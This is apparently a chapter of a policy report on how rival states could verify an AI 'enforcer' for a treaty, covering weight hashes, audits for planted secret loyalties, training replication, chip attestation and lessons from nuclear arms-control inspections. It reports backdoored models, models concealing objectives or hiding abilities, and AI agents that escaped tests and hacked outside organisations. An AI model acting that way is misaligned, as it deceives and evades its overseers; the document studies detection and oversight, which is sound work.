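The builder first has to commit to one set of weights, or it could show the inspectors a harmless model and deploy another. It can do this by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from a file. A common program, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code from a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. To cheat, the builder would need two different models with the same code. Finding such a pair by any known method would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is over three trillion attempts for every arithmetic operation in a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

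The builder can also publish hashes of the training data, the software and the copies of the model it saves during training. It should publish them as training proceeds, because if it waits until the end, it will have had months to alter the records. Inspectors can use a hash to confirm that they have the file the builder committed to, but not to learn the model's loyalties. They need separate checks to prove that the same copy is running in the data centre.

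### The inspection room

Inspectors have to run the model without being able to keep a copy. If the builder supplies the computers, it might set them up to display answers from a different model. If the inspectors bring their own, the builder will worry that these contain a way to copy the weights. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that all the parties have checked and that can run tests without exposing anyone's secrets.

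The tests may need as much protection as the weights. A government's best test cases might come from classified intelligence, and a builder that knew the tests could prepare the model for them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting where Koen van der Veen of the nonprofit OpenMined discussed audits in which the developer doesn't share its model and the auditors don't share their tests.

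The size of the weights helps protect them, since the largest models take up several terabytes. If inspectors could send out only 10 megabytes a day, enough for over a million words of notes, sending out a two-terabyte model would take more than 500 years. The limit wouldn't stop somebody from walking out with a disk or describing a clever training method in a page of notes.

AI companies currently give outsiders much less access than this. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from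 their report.

### Questioning the model

Inspectors would probably start by giving the enforcer thousands of imaginary cases. They could submit each case twice, with the names of the two states swapped, and see whether the ruling changed. This would expose a crude bias fairly easily, but a loyalty that affected only a few kinds of case might never appear in the ones they tried.

The laboratory experiment mentioned earlier, from Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), measured how much auditors' prior knowledge matters. The researchers gave auditors five levels of knowledge about models that secretly favoured a particular politician. The auditors tried five questioning techniques, 30 times each on every model. They always failed when they didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if they knew the conditions under which the loyalty operated.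 When they did know, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, but no technique worked more than about 3% of the time on another group of models.

Inspectors of an enforcer would start with a fairly good idea of whom it might favour, because they would suspect the builder first. They could also ask far more than 30 questions, so even a 3% success rate might eventually expose a loyalty. But the researchers who counted the successes already knew what the loyalty was, while a real inspector would have to recognise the revealing answer among thousands of other odd ones.

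The same experiment included something like the exchange of names. When the auditors knew everything about the loyalty, they saw the loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts with the real favourite and in 4 to 8% with other politicians substituted. When they knew only who the favourite was, an automated version of the test found no meaningful difference between the favourite and the other politicians.

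False alarms were also common. Given complete knowledge of what to look for, automated audits drew out loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of runs on the smallest model and 70% of runs on the original version, which had no planted loyalty. A government could use results like these to discredit an honest builder.

### Looking inside the model

Inspectors who have the weights can also watch the calculations inside the model as it answers. One tool breaks these calculations into features that people can sometimes name, such as "government regulation". Another shifts them in a chosen direction, for instance towards honesty. A third uses a separate AI model to describe them in words.

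The largest comparison of such tools so far is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), a benchmark of 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. In each run, an AI agent talked to one model, used one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent had 16 runs with each combination of model and tool.

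| Extra tool | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| None, only conversation | 35.5% |
| Reports from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Nudging the model towards honesty (needs the weights) | 22.3% |
| Having the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

The most successful tool didn't use the model's internals. Tools that did raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on one relatively easy group of models. On the models most resistant to questioning, they made the agent slightly worse, and the average success rate across all tools was only 22%.

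Access to the weights may still help. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and it often ignored good clues or followed bad ones. In one case a tool identified features about programming competitions, closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Models nudged towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A team of human experts with better AI assistants and several months would probably do better. But the hidden behaviours came from short additional training, and the researchers warn that behaviours spread more widely through a model might be harder to find.

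Short additional training leaves evidence that inspectors can use. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used simple tools to compare models' internal calculations before and after such training, and could tell what the training had been about. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an AI agent with these comparisons identified the subject significantly more accurately than agents that relied on questioning the model. Inspectors need an earlier copy of the model as well as the final one. The comparison would be especially useful for updates, because members who had already examined one version could look for what the builder had changed in the next.

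### Reading the data and repeating the training

Inspectors can learn things from the training data that are hard to see in the weights. The labels on the examples show, for instance, how the enforcer will probably rule on merged models. Inspecting the data is therefore a good way to check the choice of rules, even if it misses a hidden loyalty.

Inspecting the training data can sometimes reveal a loyalty too. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of several training sets and score how worrying they were. When the researchers had planted an eighth of the data, five of the seven conversations with the top score were planted ones. When they had planted about 3%, one of the three top-scoring conversations was planted, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

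To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one planted item, inspectors need a random sample of roughly three divided by the planted share. That is about 100 items if the share is 3%, and three million if it is one in a million. Software can read that many, but it also has to recognise any planted ones. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

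Reading the data is useful only if the builder trained the model on it. Inspectors could check this by repeating parts of the training. Suppose the builder saves a copy of the model at 1,000 evenly spaced points and publishes a hash of each copy and of the data used in between. The inspectors choose 50 stretches at random, start from the saved copy, train on the recorded data and see whether they arrive at the next copy. If the builder used undisclosed data in 5% of the stretches, the inspectors have a 92% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If it did so in a single stretch, they have only a 5% chance. At the rental prices estimated earlier, repeating a twentieth of a run with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $5 million to $14 million. The members of a treaty could afford to repeat much more.

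The copies may not match exactly even if the builder is honest. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard has built a prototype that solves this problem when checking a model's answers, but it lists checks on training mainly as future work. Until training checks improve, inspectors would have to accept small differences, and a builder might be able to hide something within them. If inspectors repeated the training successfully, they would know that the records are accurate, but the recorded data could still contain something harmful that nobody had noticed.

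### How much access inspectors need

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether human experts could find a model's hidden objective. Researchers trained the model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers, even by exploiting that system's mistakes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing the objective found it. Goyal and colleagues report that access to the weights and training data led to success, and that the team that could only send the model questions failed.

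The result supports opening the weights, but one team's failure is weak evidence, and the comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. In another exercise that year, human auditors who could only question models failed to identify the ones that were hiding their abilities. That failure matters for an enforcer because members would want to know whether it could do more than its builder admitted.

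Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks as stand-in auditors and tried to separate the effects of the auditor's size, the number of questions it could ask and how much of the model it could see. A larger auditor and more questions helped more than a view of the model's insides in measuring whether the model treated two groups of people differently. Seeing inside was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another.

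They also tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to one layer of the model's internal calculations was crucial, but access to more layers added little. For kinds of lies the auditor hadn't trained on, more access didn't always help, but more computing power did. An enforcer's inspectors would face something closer to these unfamiliar lies, since nobody would give them examples of loyalty to the builder to practise on.

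Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes substitute one resource for another. A builder that refused to show every layer might instead show one layer and allow auditors more questions and more computing time. Nobody has measured how much of this extra access would make up for the missing layers when auditors are looking for a hidden loyalty.

### What a clean report would be worth

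An inspection that finds nothing should reassure a rival only as far as it would have found a loyalty if there had been one. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the builder planted a loyalty, and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If *d* is the chance that they would find a real loyalty, the rival's suspicion after a clean report should be

0.5(1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.5*d*).

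| Chance of finding a real loyalty | Suspicion after a clean report |
| --- | --- |
| 22%, as on AuditBench's hardest models | 44% |
| 58%, as with AuditBench's best tool | 30% |
| 90% | 9% |

In the starting case of the earlier illustration, the rival could accept an enforcer if it thought the chance of misuse was at most 40%. If a loyalty is the only way to misuse the system, an inspection that finds nothing can lower the rival's estimate to 40%, provided the inspectors would detect a loyalty a third of the time. A rival that was nearly as well off without the treaty would accept at most a 10% chance. To meet that limit, inspectors would have to detect a loyalty about 89% of the time, and no published evidence suggests they can.

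The AuditBench figures may understate inspectors' chances of finding a hidden loyalty, since its agent was weak and didn't know whom to suspect. But a builder intending to cheat would presumably choose the kind of loyalty that is hardest to find, so the lower figure may be the better guide. Repeating the same inspection might not help much, because a method that misses a loyalty once will often miss it again. Inspectors from several countries who used different methods would have a better chance of finding it.

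Inspection can also deter cheating. If discovery would destroy the treaty and the builder's reputation, even a one-in-three chance of being caught might be enough to stop a cautious government from trying. The same chance would do less to deter a government that expected to dominate the world if it succeeded.

Better tools won't remove all doubt, because in some cases no feasible test can detect planted behaviour, according to a proof cited in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). The paper itself shows, however, that people can sometimes remove such behaviour without first detecting it.

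They give the example of a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. Because *u* randomizes the numbers being added, a fault that affects only particular values of *x* and *y* does no harm. Each attempt uses the program three times and should be right about 61% of the time (0.85³). After many attempts with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

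Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some machine learning models, but only where the right answers follow fairly simple mathematical patterns. Nobody knows how to decide whether a data centre violates a treaty by splitting the question into random pieces and adding up the answers. Members could imitate the method by removing the names of states, rewording each case and asking the enforcer several times. That might prevent some biased rulings, but members would have no proof that it worked.

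### The price of openness

The builder could avoid running a sealed room by giving every member a copy of the weights. The members could then inspect the model for as long as they liked, and the builder would lose much of its lead. If the builder also published its research, it would lose some of its advantage in know-how. Each member could use its own copy against a treacherous builder, though the member with the most chips could still run the most copies.

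If every member had a copy of the weights to inspect, every member would also have the enforcer's capabilities and could train away its restrictions. Thieves would have more places to steal the weights from. If each of ten holders had an independent 5% chance a year of losing them, the chance that at least one did would be about 40% a year (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A state planning to cheat could also use its copy to practise evading the enforcer.

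Even inspectors who copy nothing may learn how to fool the system. An inspector who discovers that it overlooks a certain type of building could report this to the other members or tell only his own government. The treaty could require inspectors to work in mixed teams and share every result, but then each government would have to reveal its secret tests.

Arms control has long had this problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to make a state's weapons transparent enough to show that it is complying, but not so transparent that it threatens the state's security. If no arrangement does both, the states go on arming even though an agreement would save them money. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold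 War. Iraq had reason to fear that inspections would threaten its security, given how American intelligence used them.

The trade-off between inspection and security is worse for an AI enforcer than for most weapons. An inspector who counts missiles learns where they are but doesn't acquire one. To check an AI properly for a hidden loyalty, an inspector wants its weights, data and training records, which are also what a thief would need to run the system and build the next one.

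Harack and colleagues call the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements, but are fairly optimistic about managing it. They think that after about five years of serious effort, states could use special hardware and the shared data centre to verify rules about computing in data centres. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons. They also say a state will transfer knowledge or chips only if it can tolerate the risk of misuse. An enforcer that can overpower any state is more like the difficult cases.

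Sealed equipment eases the trade-off most when the question is precise, such as whether the model gives the same ruling after inspectors swap the parties' names. Searching for an unknown loyalty is very slow if the equipment releases only "yes" or "no", because each clue suggests the next question. Each government could instead send its own AI inspector into the sealed room, let it investigate freely, and have the room's operators erase it after it produced a short report. The builder would have to check the report for hidden messages, and the other members would have to consider who had built the inspector.

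### The EU's power to inspect foreign models

The European Union already has a legal right to inspect foreign companies' models. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate serious risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

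Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may demand access to a model's weights, its source code, the computers hosting it, and everything the company's employees can see. Independent experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the company may object to an expert who isn't independent. In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

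The Commission may also make the company switch off logs of its inspectors' activity. An enforcer treaty would need a similar rule to keep the builder from learning the tests. But those logs might be the builder's best evidence that an inspector had copied something, so a builder facing Chinese or American intelligence officers would be much more reluctant to switch them off.

So far the Commission has asked for documents. In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests followed incidents in which the companies' agents hacked outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

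Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December or January. But the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There is no public sign that it has examined OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights. To check compliance, the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model only if the information it has requested is insufficient, so it may still examine the weights later. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests.

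The EU can make these demands because American companies want to sell to its 450 million people. It can fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. A government building an enforcer has no such sales to lose, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military or national security purposes. Treaty members would need other leverage, most obviously refusing to disarm or connect their networks until their inspectors had finished.

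## Checking the hardware and the running copy

Inspectors can approve a set of weights and record its hash, but the operator might then load a different model. Even if the operator loads the approved one, the chips might alter certain answers or send the weights to the chips' designer. The treaty's members therefore must keep checking which model is running while the enforcer is in service, and they need some reason to trust the hardware.

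### Proving which model is running

The cheapest method is attestation. An inspector sends the machine a random number. The machine calculates hashes of the software and weights it has loaded, adds the random number to show the report is fresh, and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The inspector checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the approved model. In most benchmarks on Nvidia's H100, the protected mode used for this slows a model by less than 10%. But *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions typically aren't practical for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models.

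The inspector has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever holds the keys. A government that obtained a key could forge an attestation that a machine was running a model it wasn't. A host with time to attack the hardware might do the same. In 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap a server's memory and extract keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestations.

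Inspectors who don't trust the chips can repeat some of the work on their own computers. The operator logs every input and output, along with the random numbers the model used to choose its words, and publishes a hash of each record. The inspectors pick records at random, run the approved weights on the same inputs in a sealed room, and check whether the outputs match. Repeating 1% of the work adds roughly 1% to the computing bill. If 300 random records all match, the inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the outputs came from a different model.

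A dishonest builder might need only one false ruling, though. The members could probably recompute every accusation and penalty, because there would be few of them. But a substitute model that favoured its builder would mostly produce false all-clears, so the members would have to recompute a large share of those as well. They would also discover a substitution only after the model had ruled. The enforcer could wait for them to check a ruling before freezing an account, but perhaps not before stopping a cyberattack. The inspectors also can't sample a record that the operator never made, so they have to trust that the log is complete.

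A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator show that an output came from the approved weights without revealing them. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking a multiplication is much easier than doing it. Suppose the operator claims that table *A* times table *B* equals table *C*, where each table has 10,000 rows and columns. Redoing this in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. The inspector can instead multiply a random column of 10,000 numbers by *B* and then by *A*, multiply the original column by *C*, and compare the two results. This takes only 300 million multiplications, and if any entry in *C* is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ. A zero-knowledge proof links many checks of this general kind and hides the tables cryptographically. The inspector receives the output and a short file proving that it came from the approved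 weights.

Producing that file is the slow part. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, thousands of times as long as the pass itself. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers have been reducing this overhead, and real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible in the next few years. The inspector would have to trust the mathematics and the computer that checks the proof, but not the operator's chips. A proof could be valid even if the input were a forged satellite photograph, because it covers only the calculation.

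An operator could pass all these tests and still run another model on chips it hadn't declared. Sensors that record a building's power use could help expose this. Their data is coarse, so they are less likely to leak secrets, and a host may find their readings harder to fake than reports from its own chips.

### The Trilateral Initiative

Arms controllers have been trying since the 1990s to build a measuring device that the host trusts to protect its secrets and the inspector trusts to report accurately. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to put plutonium from weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring. Ordinary instruments would have shown the inspectors secret details of the weapons. Shea, who headed the IAEA office for this work, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the group first looked for an instrument that could measure freely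 without being able to extract any secrets, but didn't find one.

The group chose an information barrier instead. Sensitive instruments would measure a container inside a shielded cabinet, compare the results with agreed limits, and release only a pass or a fail. They would check whether the container held plutonium, whether it held less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as in weapons, and whether the plutonium's mass was above an agreed minimum. The group decided not to try to prove that the plutonium had come from a warhead, which would have put more secrets at risk.

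*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design of the resulting detector, called AVNG. Its computers would have no hard drives and would keep secret readings only in memory that emptied when the power went off. They would run programs from chips that nobody could rewrite. If anyone broke into the system during a secret measurement, a separate watchdog circuit would cut the power.

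Inspectors could test the detector in an open mode, in which it measured unclassified plutonium and displayed its full readings. These tests were evidence about the secret mode only if the detector worked the same way in both. The designers therefore used two computers. One controlled the mode, and the other took the measurements and could receive nothing from the first. The measuring computer could not detect a test, so nobody could program it to report accurately only during tests. Hiding tests from an enforcer would be much harder, because it could often infer from the documents in a case whether the case was real.

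Russian engineers built the detector to specifications that both countries had written, and demonstrated it in June 2009 at a nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov. The American observers had to stay in a conference room outside the secure area. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* how they satisfied themselves that the videos they watched each afternoon were genuine. They telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. They also handed over objects the Russians couldn't have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's video. Once, they chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next.

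Luke (2010), an American participant, concludes in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that adversaries can design an instrument together but that it takes a great deal of work. The experts met twice a year in the early stages and spoke every month. Even so, the demonstration came more than eleven years after the technical work began, and many of the original staff had left by then.

The agreement the detector was meant for had also collapsed. In November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to agreeing on a model text. But the Bush administration rejected a disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Putin's government was less supportive than its predecessor. A separate American-Russian deal on disposing of plutonium had already drawn attention away from it. In 2002 the parties declared the initiative a success and left each country to negotiate its own agreement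 with the IAEA. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* reports that those negotiations never took place.

The official working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent IAEA verification. That seems a little optimistic. Two American prototypes had developed faults that appeared only in secure mode, and the engineers lost a lot of time tracing these faults because the barrier hid the diagnostic information from them too. The parties hadn't agreed on the minimum mass by late 2001, and nobody demonstrated the Russian-built detector until 2009. The initiative ended for political reasons, but the equipment wasn't ready for routine use either.

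### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. They agreed on one design and each built a prototype, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). The device ran on batteries, measured gamma rays and showed a green or red light. It used ordinary commercial components in removable modules, so an inspector could ask the host to replace a module and then thoroughly examine the one removed.

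Both prototypes worked in an exercise in June 2009. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, Britain played the inspector, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. But the exercise left out the hardest part, checking whether the host had tampered with the equipment it supplied.

Norway and the United Kingdom swapped roles in 2010, with the Norwegians acting as inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. Their report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), describes how badly secrecy hindered the inspection. The British hosts wouldn't provide plans of the building or explain how they had made the container. The Norwegians couldn't tell whether the host could fool a detector in that building, and left without a suitable inspection plan. The partners later tested the detector on real plutonium and wrote its software in two programming languages to see which version was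 easier to check. They still call the detector a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. Britain and Norway are also allies, so their project is weaker evidence about what rivals would accept.

### Simple parts and old ones

*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) says that the processor is likely to be the most complex component of a treaty device and so the hardest to verify. It might contain what Russian and American researchers call a hidden switch, which makes a device give correct results in tests and false ones in use. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) argues that inspectors with full documentation would find a hidden switch in software. They might miss one in hardware, because nobody can quickly compare the silicon in a finished chip with its documentation.

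They wanted everything to be as simple as possible, with no operating system, circuit boards with only two layers so that every connection was visible, and common parts from several makers bought on the open market. They admitted that these measures couldn't rule out a hidden switch, so they also tried to stop anyone from activating one. A shielded case would block outside signals, and detectors would wipe the memory if they sensed any.

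The same defence would work poorly for an enforcer. The plutonium detector received radiation and a few commands from buttons, but an enforcer has to read huge numbers of documents and images from the states it monitors. Any of these could contain the signal that activates a hidden switch.

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, simplified the processor much further. Their prototype uses the 6502, a 1970s chip that powered the Apple II home computer. It has only about 3,500 transistors, and Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes Kütt as saying that scientists "can literally check every transistor". The chip's age also makes a backdoor less likely, because a manufacturer in the 1970s had little reason to plant one for warhead inspections that might take place fifty years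 later.

### Choosing units at random

Inspectors can also protect themselves by choosing at random which units to take apart. In the method described by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, the host presents several supposedly identical units. The inspectors randomly choose some for the measurements and others to take home, where they have the time and equipment to dismantle them completely. The host doesn't know in advance which units the inspectors will dismantle, so it can't safely alter only the ones in use. The method also has appeal for hosts. In the 2010 exercise, the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment but agreed to random selection, according to a UK government presentation (2012).

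Suppose the host has altered 5 of 100 units and the inspectors take 20 apart. The chance that they miss all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

so they have about a 68% chance of finding at least one. If the host has altered only one unit, the chance is 20%, and if it has altered ten, it is about 90%. These figures assume that the inspectors always recognise an altered unit when they open it. If they recognise one only half the time, their chance of catching a host who has altered five units falls to 41%.

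Random selection protects against a host who tampers with some of the units, but it doesn't help if the designer has put the same flaw into every unit. All 20 dismantled units will then match each other and the official drawings, and inspectors who don't recognise the flaw in the first unit probably won't recognise it in the twentieth. The two sides have to find this kind of flaw when they examine the design itself.

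MacArthur and colleagues warn against treating the method as a complete solution. The units in use have to remain identical to the dismantled ones, which is hard to guarantee when the units in use spend months in the host's building.

### Did the two sides ever trust the same chip?

Cankaya writes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that arms control researchers spent three decades trying and failing to build electronics that both sides could trust. Advocates of AI treaties sometimes make the narrower claim that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design they both trusted.

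The narrower claim seems to be right. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a trusted processor, and a Russian laboratory in Snezhinsk evaluated it and then started developing its own. There is no public record of the two governments approving either one. Kütt and Glaser conclude that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted information barrier.

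But calling AVNG a failure is misleading. The two countries wrote its specifications together, Russia built it from commercial modules, and American observers left the demonstration with more confidence in it. The countries had no jointly trusted chip, so they relied on open designs, known plutonium samples and surprise requests. However, they never had to rely on the detector when a lie would have endangered either country, so AVNG shows that rivals can develop a fairly simple device together, but not that either would depend on one for its security.

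### What carries over to a data centre

A data centre running an enforcer is a much harder case than a plutonium detector.

| | Plutonium detector | Data centre running an enforcer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it has to decide | Three yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance | Any case that arises under the treaty |
| What comes in | Radiation and a few button presses | Documents, images and sensor data from many states |
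| Hardware to check | A few modules | Thousands of chips or more |
| Transistors in a processor | About 3,500, if it is a 6502 | 80 billion in an H100 |
| Suppliers | Many makers of common parts | Mostly Nvidia for design and Taiwan's TSMC for manufacture |

Harack and colleagues report that there is no known way to image all the transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. Inspectors who dismantle a sample therefore learn little about the remaining chips, and even with a microscope they might miss something. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Tallinn University of Technology describes a test chip that leaks data by slightly varying the power it draws.

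The number of chips also makes tampering harder for inspectors to find. Harack and colleagues point out that in some designs a single altered chip could expose large amounts of secret data. If one of 16,000 chips is altered and the inspectors destroy 160, they have a 1% chance of finding it. At the earlier estimate of $40,000 a chip, the destroyed chips would cost $6.4 million.

A supplier could also build the same flaw into every chip, and each superpower already suspects the other's suppliers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that the chips had any. American regulators have banned new telecoms equipment from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, for security reasons. The two countries could build an advanced chip together, but Harack and colleagues expect companies and governments to resist revealing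 their most valuable trade secrets to a rival.

The members could use this mutual suspicion by running every important case on both American and Chinese chips. A backdoor that changed rulings in America's favour would show up as a disagreement between the two, unless both suppliers had agreed to plant the same one. The members would have to allow for rounding differences between the two designs. Using both sets of chips would also make leaks more likely, because both suppliers' chips would hold the weights and everyone's secrets.

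*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a data centre in which the parties don't have to jointly trust any digital component. They would share only analog parts that both sides can inspect. A simple glass splitter, for example, can divide the light in a fibre-optic cable and send the same signal to each side's own computer. Each side then checks the other's results. Cankaya acknowledges that turning the light back into data takes a complex processor, and that even one government may need years to secure the supply chain for such processors.

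Old chips are far too slow to run an enforcer, but they might still be useful for controlling what data leaves the building. An enforcer that only monitors takes in a lot of data but sends out very little. The limit of 10 megabytes a day suggested earlier for inspectors works out to about 116 bytes a second. At that rate, a 6502 running at a million cycles a second would have about 8,600 cycles for each byte, which is plenty for copying and counting. If all outgoing data had to pass through this chip, both sides could inspect its every transistor. It couldn't be used to check whether a ruling was honest, but it could enforce the limit and so keep the weights inside.

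Harack and colleagues estimate that all this would take about five years to develop, which looks optimistic given that the AVNG project took eleven to answer three questions. A frightened government might spend far more than that project had. But *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests that states would currently probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security is a fairly low priority for them.

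A narrow exit would suit a monitor much better than the strongest kind of enforcer, which would need fast outside connections to break into a violator's networks or direct weapons. A chip from the 1970s couldn't check the traffic on those connections.

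## Co-design by rival states

Searching a finished enforcer for a hidden loyalty is hard because somebody else built it. Two rival states could avoid part of that search through co-design, in which they specify, build and check one system together, and each can see and veto every step. The idea began as a proposal for how AI systems might make deals with one another and later became a proposal for governments.

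### Secure joint construction

In *trade or merge?*, a July 2008 post to an AI mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai compared AI systems that want to cooperate with companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each side hides what it knows. If they merge instead, they have to keep making sure that managers and staff serve the owners. Dai argued that two AI systems could merge without this continuing supervision. They would create a third system to pursue a weighted average of their goals and give it all their resources. They would have to check the new system only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing system is running.

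Tim Freeman, who wrote on the same mailing list, described a way to do the checking. An AI could prove what code it ran by letting a new machine replace it. Both parties would watch the construction to see which code went in, and then the old AI would hand over its resources and shut down. Dai noticed that two AIs could merge the same way if both shut down at the end. He called the technique "secure joint construction".

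Dai saw a way to make it safe for one party to hand over its resources first, as one apparently must. If both parties hand over their resources, the new machine carries out their agreement. If only one does, the machine acts as that party would have acted alone, so the party loses nothing by going first. In theory, such a machine can enforce any agreement that gives each party at least what it could have guaranteed itself without an agreement.

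For states, this would in principle solve the sequencing problem of 1946. The United States could move its cyber defences to the joint system, and if China didn't follow, the system would work for the United States. In practice, American officials would need to know whether China had moved all its defences or only nine-tenths of them. The United States would also be relying on a system that Chinese engineers knew in detail, so it would be worse off than before if China backed out.

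Freeman and Dai were also thinking of programs whose code both parties could read, unlike the weights of a trained model. Two governments could watch every batch of training data go in, which would make it much harder for either to add secret examples, but they would still have to test the model to find out what it had learned.

### Replacing both sides' systems

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of the arrival of superintelligence, applies the idea to the United States and China. In one of its two endings, both countries have built terrifying arsenals by 2029 with the help of superhuman AI. The two countries' AIs propose a truce. Together they design a successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them both, and the hardware it will run on. Its official purpose is to help America, China and everyone else flourish.

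Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why the two countries wouldn't need to trust each other during the replacement. If one backed out 30% of the way through, it would have to fight the 30% of its own systems that already obeyed the treaty, as well as everything its rival had. Either country could hide a few data centres running the old AI, but once most of its systems were new, the new ones would be bound to find and expose them.

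They consider co-design impossible today because nobody can yet reliably make an AI follow a written specification. They argue that once somebody can, it will be just as easy to make an AI follow a treaty. Monitoring the replacement would still be difficult.

### When defection would pay: an illustration

Some simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows when the threat would be strong enough. Suppose the stronger country's systems have a total strength of *r*, the weaker country's have a strength of 1, and both countries have replaced the same fraction *x*. All the new systems fight whichever country defects. If the stronger country defects, it has only its remaining old systems, with a strength of *r*(1 − *x*). It has to fight its own new systems, with a strength of *rx*, and all of its rival's. Defection pays as long as

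*r*(1 − *x*) > 1 + *rx*,

which is the same as saying that *x* is below (1 − 1/*r*)/2.

| Strength of the stronger country (weaker = 1) | Defection pays until this share is replaced |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Never pays |
| 1.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 45% |

If two countries had 100 units of strength each and one defected when 30% of its systems were new, it would have 70 units against 130: its rival's 100 plus the 30 in its own new systems. A country twice as strong as its rival could win by defecting until a quarter of its systems were new. At 30% it would lose, but a country three times as strong would still win. Once half of a country's systems are new, it can't win by defecting, however large its lead, because its new systems at least cancel out its old ones. The weaker country can't win by defecting at any stage.

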